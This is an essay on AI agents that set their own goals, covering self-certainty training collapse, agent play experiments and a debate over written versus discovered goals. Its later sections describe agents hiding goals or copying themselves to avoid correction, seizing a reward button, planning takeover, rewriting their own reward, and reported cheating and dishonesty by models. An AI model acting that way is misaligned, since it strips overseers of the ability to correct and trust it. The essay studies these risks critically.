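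Self-certainty has no upper limit. It rises as the model gives less probability to the other tokens, so the model can always raise its score by becoming more confident, whether or not it is right. Zhao and colleagues also saw collapses when they rewarded low entropy, a similar measure of confidence, and when they optimised self-certainty directly instead of comparing solutions within a group. With their final method, the penalty for drifting from the original model worked best at a moderate strength.

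It is still unclear when such a collapse occurs. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether rewarding average self-certainty leads to lasting improvement, and proposes using the signal selectively. Its method compares solutions with one another at several levels of certainty, then gives each a yes-or-no reward. The paper reports better results than earlier methods of this kind. But the rewards still come entirely from the model's own probabilities, so they would not expose a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

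### An agent that sets its own exercises

Developers who train a model this way usually have a target in mind, such as better mathematics. Other researchers have given trained models no target. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) turned a small model, Qwen3-4B, into an autotelic agent, one that sets its own goals. They gave it a folder of files and instructed it to propose a task, solve it and save notes for its next run.

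Without a user, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that recognise perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the training data, where such exercises are common.

The agent explored its folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. When it failed to record a task, it sometimes set itself the same one again. A user could steer it towards more novel tasks, but the agent didn't save the advice, so the effect soon wore off. These are informal observations of one small model. Nachkov and colleagues expect that models could do much better if developers trained them to choose tasks, which this model had probably never practised.

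### A population with three prompts

*TerraLingua* (2026) compared different amounts of motivation in the prompt. In each run, 20 agents, all using the same language model, started out on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Every step cost an agent one unit of energy, which it could replace by finding food. It died if it ran out of energy or after 100 steps. Agents could also send messages, give or steal energy, produce offspring, and leave written notes for others to read and change. The prompt ended in one of three ways:

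- *No motivation.* It gave only the rules of the world and the available actions.
- *Minimal motivation.* It added that the agent had "no set goal" and could explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight or do anything else it liked.
- *Creative motivation.* It said that the agent was driven by a desire to create and innovate.

The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

| Motivation in the prompt | Average survival of the population | Notes written per agent |
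|---|---|---|
| None | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| Minimal | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Creative | 108 steps | 9.6 |

The creative agents wrote many notes but hardly looked for food or reproduced. Their populations lasted little longer than the maximum life of one agent, so most of them ended with the first generation. The other two versions survived about equally well. They differed by 80 steps, which means little with five runs each. The minimal prompt produced more notes, but it also suggested a list of things to do.

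The agents with "no motivation" had some direction too. Their prompt called each one a living being, explained what would kill it, and listed personality traits, including a reproductive drive, that were supposed to determine how it acted. A language model could infer from this that it was supposed to stay alive and have offspring. The agents' long survival therefore doesn't show that agents discover the value of survival by going hungry.

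Agents mostly cooperated under all the prompts. *TerraLingua* connects this to the models' earlier training on human ratings, which favours helpful behaviour. Its logs support that explanation, since one agent left the note "I'm here to help and collaborate" at the first step, before the world had responded to anything.

The environment still affected how agents treated one another. In another version, agents had the same model and minimal prompt as before but couldn't see the notes others had left. They helped each other less and were more aggressive than agents in any other version.

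### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos and colleagues tested whether an AI agent would play without being asked to. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island it had never seen. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score. The researchers started the agent with the word "Begin", and whenever it stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the island and the conversation reset, and only the agent's own files remained.

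Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there. They climbed hills, stacked towers, threw cubes through the ring and bowled with the rock. One spelled its name in cubes. Another drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its list first to avoid repeats. A third celebrated a record of 50 juggling catches, then noticed that the cubes had never really been in the air, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

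Cloos and colleagues had a language model rate the agents' logs for four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity pursued for its own sake. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each sign as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. The ratings cover only behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything.

The agents also learned something useful. Cloos and colleagues gave them four tasks they hadn't prepared for and compared them with 13 newcomers.

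- Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of the newcomers.
- Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, and newcomers 3.5.
- More than half of the newcomers failed to throw a block onto that point from the ground, while only three experienced agents failed.
- The groups did about equally well at building one tall tower, but two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

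The model's weights never changed, so the agents could only have carried this knowledge in their files. Almost all of them had discovered that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes. When the researchers deleted this from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it while jumping, which the designers hadn't known the simulator allowed.

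The agents' files included a description of them as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without this description and with a shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But these agents still had a template for their notes, with instructions to record techniques and to write down what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, which comes close to suggesting experiments. Without the hourly resets, agents also became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

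### Found in the world or carried over from training?

Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain what the agents did, because the island was new and the agents gained knowledge that helped them later. This argument is convincing for techniques, since no text could have taught an agent that this simulator lets it throw higher in mid-jump. It is less convincing for aims, because the agents played basketball and one laid out Orion in cubes, although nothing on the island resembled a basketball court or a night sky. Even climbing may have come partly from language, since the agents observed the island as text in which the two high points were called "Peak" and "Spire".

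To separate the two sources, the researchers kept the world the same and changed the model. They put five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 on the island, with the full prompt. Both groups took up far fewer activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground, so the island alone doesn't produce the play. Each of these models ran in a different coding assistant, so the software may account for some of the difference, but it can't explain the gap between Opus and Haiku.

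Results are harder to interpret when an experiment keeps the model and changes the world, as *TerraLingua* did by hiding the notes. An agent that behaves differently in a new world may have found a new aim, or only a new way to pursue an old one. A better test on the island would be to swap the names, calling a ditch the Spire and giving the highest hill only a number. Agents that headed for the ditch would be following the name.

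The most informative comparison would be between two models trained on the same text, except that one model's text contained nothing about bowling or similar games. Developers could put both models on the island. If only the model that had read about bowling rolled the rock at blocks, the aim probably came from the text. If both did, the island would be a more likely source. Testing a model before and after its training on human ratings would show whether that training accounts for the friendly notes. None of these three studies made either comparison. The first would be expensive with a large model, and it would be difficult to remove every description of people knocking things over for fun.

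Even if the second model did take up bowling, it could only have learned from the island that blocks fall over when a rock hits them. Nothing on the island marks fallen blocks as better than standing ones, so any tendency to set them up and knock them down again would have to come from the model or its instructions.

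## Is it safer to state an agent's goals or to let it find them?

An agent that decides to go bowling on a simulated island does no harm, but an agent running a power station could do real harm with a goal it found for itself. A goal that people wrote for it could also be wrong. One way to compare the two options is to suppose that the agent's goal is wrong, then ask who can notice and what they can change.

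### The case for writing the goal down

If the office manager writes a reward function, her colleagues can read it before the robot moves. The caretaker might point out that it leaves out the battery, and she can add a line. The robot may still learn a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did, but people can compare its behaviour with the written reward function. If the robot forms its own goals, people can only infer them from what it does.

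People who favour written goals also doubt that a clever agent would come to care about people by itself. They rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a program that learns to win at Reversi will become just as skilful at losing if somebody reverses its reward. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, so we can't infer from it which goals a clever agent is likely to have. It is even compatible with there being moral facts that would motivate some agents.

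In 2021, Turner and several colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open. Suppose the mail robot is at a junction and its reward depends only on where it ends up. On the left is a switch that turns it off for good, and on the right are three rooms, any of which it can settle in. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these four outcomes. In 6 of them, being off has the highest value, and in the other 18, one of the rooms does. So three quarters of these reward functions make it best to turn right.

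The general proof works by swapping the values a reward assigns to different endings. If a reward ranks being switched off as the best ending, swapping that value with a room's value gives a reward under which staying on is best. Turner and colleagues showed that such swaps are possible whenever the futures available to an agent after one action include a copy of those available after another. This is consistent with the earlier result that opposite rewards cancel out, because that result was about a robot that commits itself before it knows its reward.

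The theorem treats all the shuffled rewards alike, but the manager doesn't pick hers at random. She could choose one that makes it best for the robot to switch off when she asks. The count also depends on how the states are listed. If being off in three different places counted as three endings, switching off would lead to as many endings as staying on. And the theorem describes optimal policies in a finite, fully observable environment. Turner later argued that training need not produce the best policy for its reward, so the theorem doesn't show that a trained agent will resist being switched off. It still gives a reason not to assume that a goal nobody chose carefully will be harmless, whether an agent found it or a designer wrote it in a hurry.

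An advantage of a written goal is that anyone who reads it or watches the robot may notice if it is wrong. The manager can then rewrite the goal and retrain the robot, as long as the robot doesn't interfere.

### The case for letting the agent work out what matters

Written goals have a poor record. Agents misread them, as in CoinRun, or over-optimise them, as in reward hacking. Campolo, in *Free agents*, adds that even an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would carry out any moral mistakes they contained. Campolo would prefer an agent that can revise its own values by thinking. It would have three parts:

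- a model of the world, which records how actions lead from one state to another;
- an evaluation, which gives each state a number and which the designer chooses at the start;
- reasoning, which consists of mental actions such as storing, comparing and changing information in a private workspace.

The agent learns to use its mental actions by trial and error, the same way it learns to move. It counts as "free" because its reasoning can change the evaluation.

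Campolo explains how this could happen with a robot that has a silly rule: once it has seen yellow, it must believe that yellow is the most important colour. At first the belief has no effect, because other rules determine what the robot does. But the robot also has a monitor that checks for conflicts between its actions and its beliefs about value. When the monitor finds one, it changes the action to fit the belief, so the robot wears yellow shoes on New Year's Eve instead of red ones. If learned reasoning replaces the silly rule, the robot becomes a free agent. Even then, the monitor changes actions to fit beliefs, and a programmer could just as easily have built one that changed beliefs to fit actions.

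Campolo thinks that a free agent could improve on its makers' morality, and that one built 500 years ago would have pointed out that witch-hunts were a terrible idea. By watching crops and cattle, the agent could learn that the accused women had not harmed them, but it couldn't learn in the same way that burning innocent people is wrong. A commenter on *Free agents* similarly objects that the agent needs some idea of what counts as evidence about values before it can make progress.

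Campolo replies to another critic that reasoning can take values beyond instinct, since some people worry about the suffering of snakes and insects even though they instinctively dislike them. That is true, but those people probably cared about some creatures to begin with, and reasoning extended their concern to others. Reasoning could not do this for an agent that started with no such concern. In a note added in 2025, Campolo also says that the model leaves many details underspecified.

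If a free agent's values went wrong, its designer would notice that it disagreed with her, but she might not know which of them was mistaken, because the agent is supposed to see further than she does. Campolo also expects that changing such an agent would take a major overhaul or complete retraining. Campolo considers this a protection against misuse, but it would equally obstruct well-meaning people trying to correct the agent. Campolo points out that freedom of thought doesn't require freedom of action. If people allowed the agent only to answer questions, its bad values could do harm only through bad advice.

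Another proposal is modelled on child development. The agent starts with a few simple needs, such as being close to a caregiver, exploring and acting independently. These needs conflict, because an infant in its mother's arms can't explore the room. But if the infant finds that a smile from across the room partly makes up for not being held, it can explore and still feel close, and getting smiles becomes a goal in itself. Through further compromises, the child comes to want praise, good marks and acceptance by society.

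An agent with competing needs would be unlikely to sacrifice everything for one of them, and if it needed approval, it would have a reason to listen to people. But the proposal's author concedes that the process is chaotic and its outcomes somewhat unpredictable. People could watch for bad behaviour, as parents do, and respond with disapproval or a change of surroundings. But an agent that wants smiles can also get them by hiding whatever would stop them, just as the robotic claw won approval by only seeming to grasp the ball. Parents also face less risk, because a small child can't do much damage while it is learning.

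### Measurements from the world, chosen by the user

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose mixing stated and found goals. They object to rewards based on human "prejudgement", where an expert rates an agent's suggestion before anyone has tried it. An agent trained this way can't discover a good idea that the expert underrates. They want *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. For example, an expert might judge a cake from its recipe, while a grounded reward would depend on whether the person who ate it liked it.

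No single measurement would suit every user, so they suggest choosing the reward in stages:

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network turns measurements relevant to that goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, into a single reward.
3. The agent learns to increase this reward, mostly without human help.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

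Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*. The upper level changes the reward to get better feedback from the user, and the lower level changes the agent's behaviour to get more reward. A small amount of user feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning.

Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as evidence that experience can take an agent beyond human examples. This mathematics program started with about 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker can determine definitively whether a proof is correct, and nothing comparable exists for a user's wellbeing. They acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

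Basing a reward on measurements doesn't determine whether they should rise or fall either. Their list of possible signals includes profit, hunger, energy consumption and "pleasure/pain", and someone has to choose the direction for each. A lower resting heart rate is often a sign of fitness, but a reward that kept rising as the rate fell would be highest if the user's heart stopped.

They expect users to catch such mistakes. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the goals they set for each other when someone games the system, and add that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also accept that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms could be harder to interpret.

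This scheme relies on the user to notice a wrong goal and lets them change it just by complaining. A user who dislikes a diet can correct the goal very easily, but the scheme is less useful if the harm takes years to appear, falls on someone else, or comes from an agent that has learned to keep its user content.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that such agents are coming but thinks this plan for controlling them would fail. He works on aligning agents that learn by reinforcement, and says no one, himself included, has a good plan yet.

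Byrnes begins with how engineers correct agents now. In one boat-racing game, an agent collected points by spinning in circles while its boat was on fire. Engineers who see this can add rewards for following the course and train the agent again. He expects this cycle to keep working, and to be profitable, for quite a while. It will fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the engineers as another obstacle. An agent that expects people to change its goal might hide the goal or copy itself to another computer, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

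An agent that never stops learning would discover most of its mistakes when it received the rewards for them. But this would be too late for some plans, especially if the agent had changed its own reward function. Byrnes compares such a change to an alcoholic taking disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, so that his future rewards suit his present values. We would admire this in a person, but if an agent did it, its programmer would lose much of her control over what it learned next.

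Byrnes also doesn't expect the agent to pick up good intentions by watching people. If you see a man join a queue and come away with ice cream, you learn how to get ice cream, but this gives you a reason to queue only if you already want some. Most people would also feel some urge to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to inborn social drives. Language models can be kind because training on human text leads them to reproduce human behaviour. An agent that learned almost entirely from rewards would have neither source of kindness, so it might cooperate only when doing so benefited it.

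His main objection to the bi-level scheme is that all its options may be bad. He imagines a small learning system that adjusts the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, guided by a "good" button and a "bad" button. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit" because every combination of weights might make a powerful agent dangerous, in which case a clever way of choosing among them would not help.

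A version with two measurements shows how this could happen. Suppose the mail robot's reward is

a × letters scanned − b × noise reading

and the manager's feedback sets a and b, which are both positive. A robot that works honestly scans 40 letters and has a noise reading of 30. Another scans every letter five times and drops a mailbag over the microphone, so it gets 200 scans and a reading of 5. The second robot has the higher reward whatever a and b are. The manager can complain about the noise as often as she likes, but changing the weights will never make honest work the better choice.

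Byrnes admits that he may have misunderstood the scheme, and "Every option is bad" is too strong as a general claim. Silver and Sutton's network could take in everything the agent observes, including the mailbag on the microphone, rather than only weighting a fixed list, so some setting of the network might reward honest work. But the feedback would lead to that setting only if the manager noticed the mailbag, or if the network generalised correctly from other tricks she had noticed.

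The agent could come to pursue the feedback itself. Silver and Sutton note that one can regard the feedback as the agent's overall objective. In the comments on his post, Byrnes says that an agent rewarded whenever somebody pressed a button would probably try to take control of the button. But like Turner's trash robot, it wouldn't necessarily short-circuit the wire behind the wall to get the reward signal directly. A commenter replied that a slightly cleverer agent would look one step closer to the reward.

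Byrnes also considers limiting the agent to short-term rewards, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. This would give it less reason to plan a takeover, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

He was more optimistic in 2025 about the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model, calling it a minor problem that developers would soon correct without new ideas. More than a year later, METR detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that correcting a model's faults after noticing them is harder than even this critic expected.

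### Designing a reward for kindness

Byrnes doesn't think the problem is impossible, since some people are both very capable and kind. He argues that something in the human brain's reward system must make kindness feel good, and that researchers might be able to copy it. He later called for a new field of *reward function design*. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

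In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects misspecified rewards to become a serious problem again because programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. A programmer can ask a language model to be considerate, but she can't put "be considerate" into a reward function without some way to compute it. She could have a language model do the scoring, but the agent would be rewarded for anything the model scored as considerate, even if it wasn't.

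As Ngo and colleagues described, a reward based only on outward behaviour can also teach an agent to avoid getting caught, because people punish only the misbehaviour they detect. Byrnes thinks human social drives work differently because they respond partly to what a person is thinking. Similarly, believing that a large spider is nearby is unpleasant even when you can't see it. If only the sight were unpleasant, you could solve the problem by closing your eyes. In the same way, people can feel distress about a friend who is suffering far away, or feel proud of something nobody has seen by imagining how a friend would react.

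To give an agent a reward like this, engineers would have to read some of its thoughts. They might then notice a bad plan before the agent acted on it. But if they misread the thoughts, training could favour plans they missed. Byrnes has only tentative hypotheses about how the brain does this.

Another suggestion is to search for good rewards by simulating many agents that have to cooperate. Byrnes agrees that trial and error could help set the strength of each drive, since people differ, for example, in how much they care about status. But he thinks researchers first need a set of candidate rewards that includes some good ones. Even then, a reward that worked in the simulation could fail outside it, because the agents might feel compassion for one another but not for people.

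In the comments, Byrnes also discussed what to do if nobody can predict where an agent's values will lead. People could give the agent social and moral drives they approve of, then accept whatever it came to want after learning and reflection. He compared this to parents leaving the future to their children. A commenter objected that parents can take that risk only because later generations have been able to repair earlier mistakes, while a powerful AI could make a mistake permanent, for example by locking in its own values. Byrnes agreed that such an AI would be an irreversible single point of failure, but he doubted that people could avoid building one and was looking for the least bad option.
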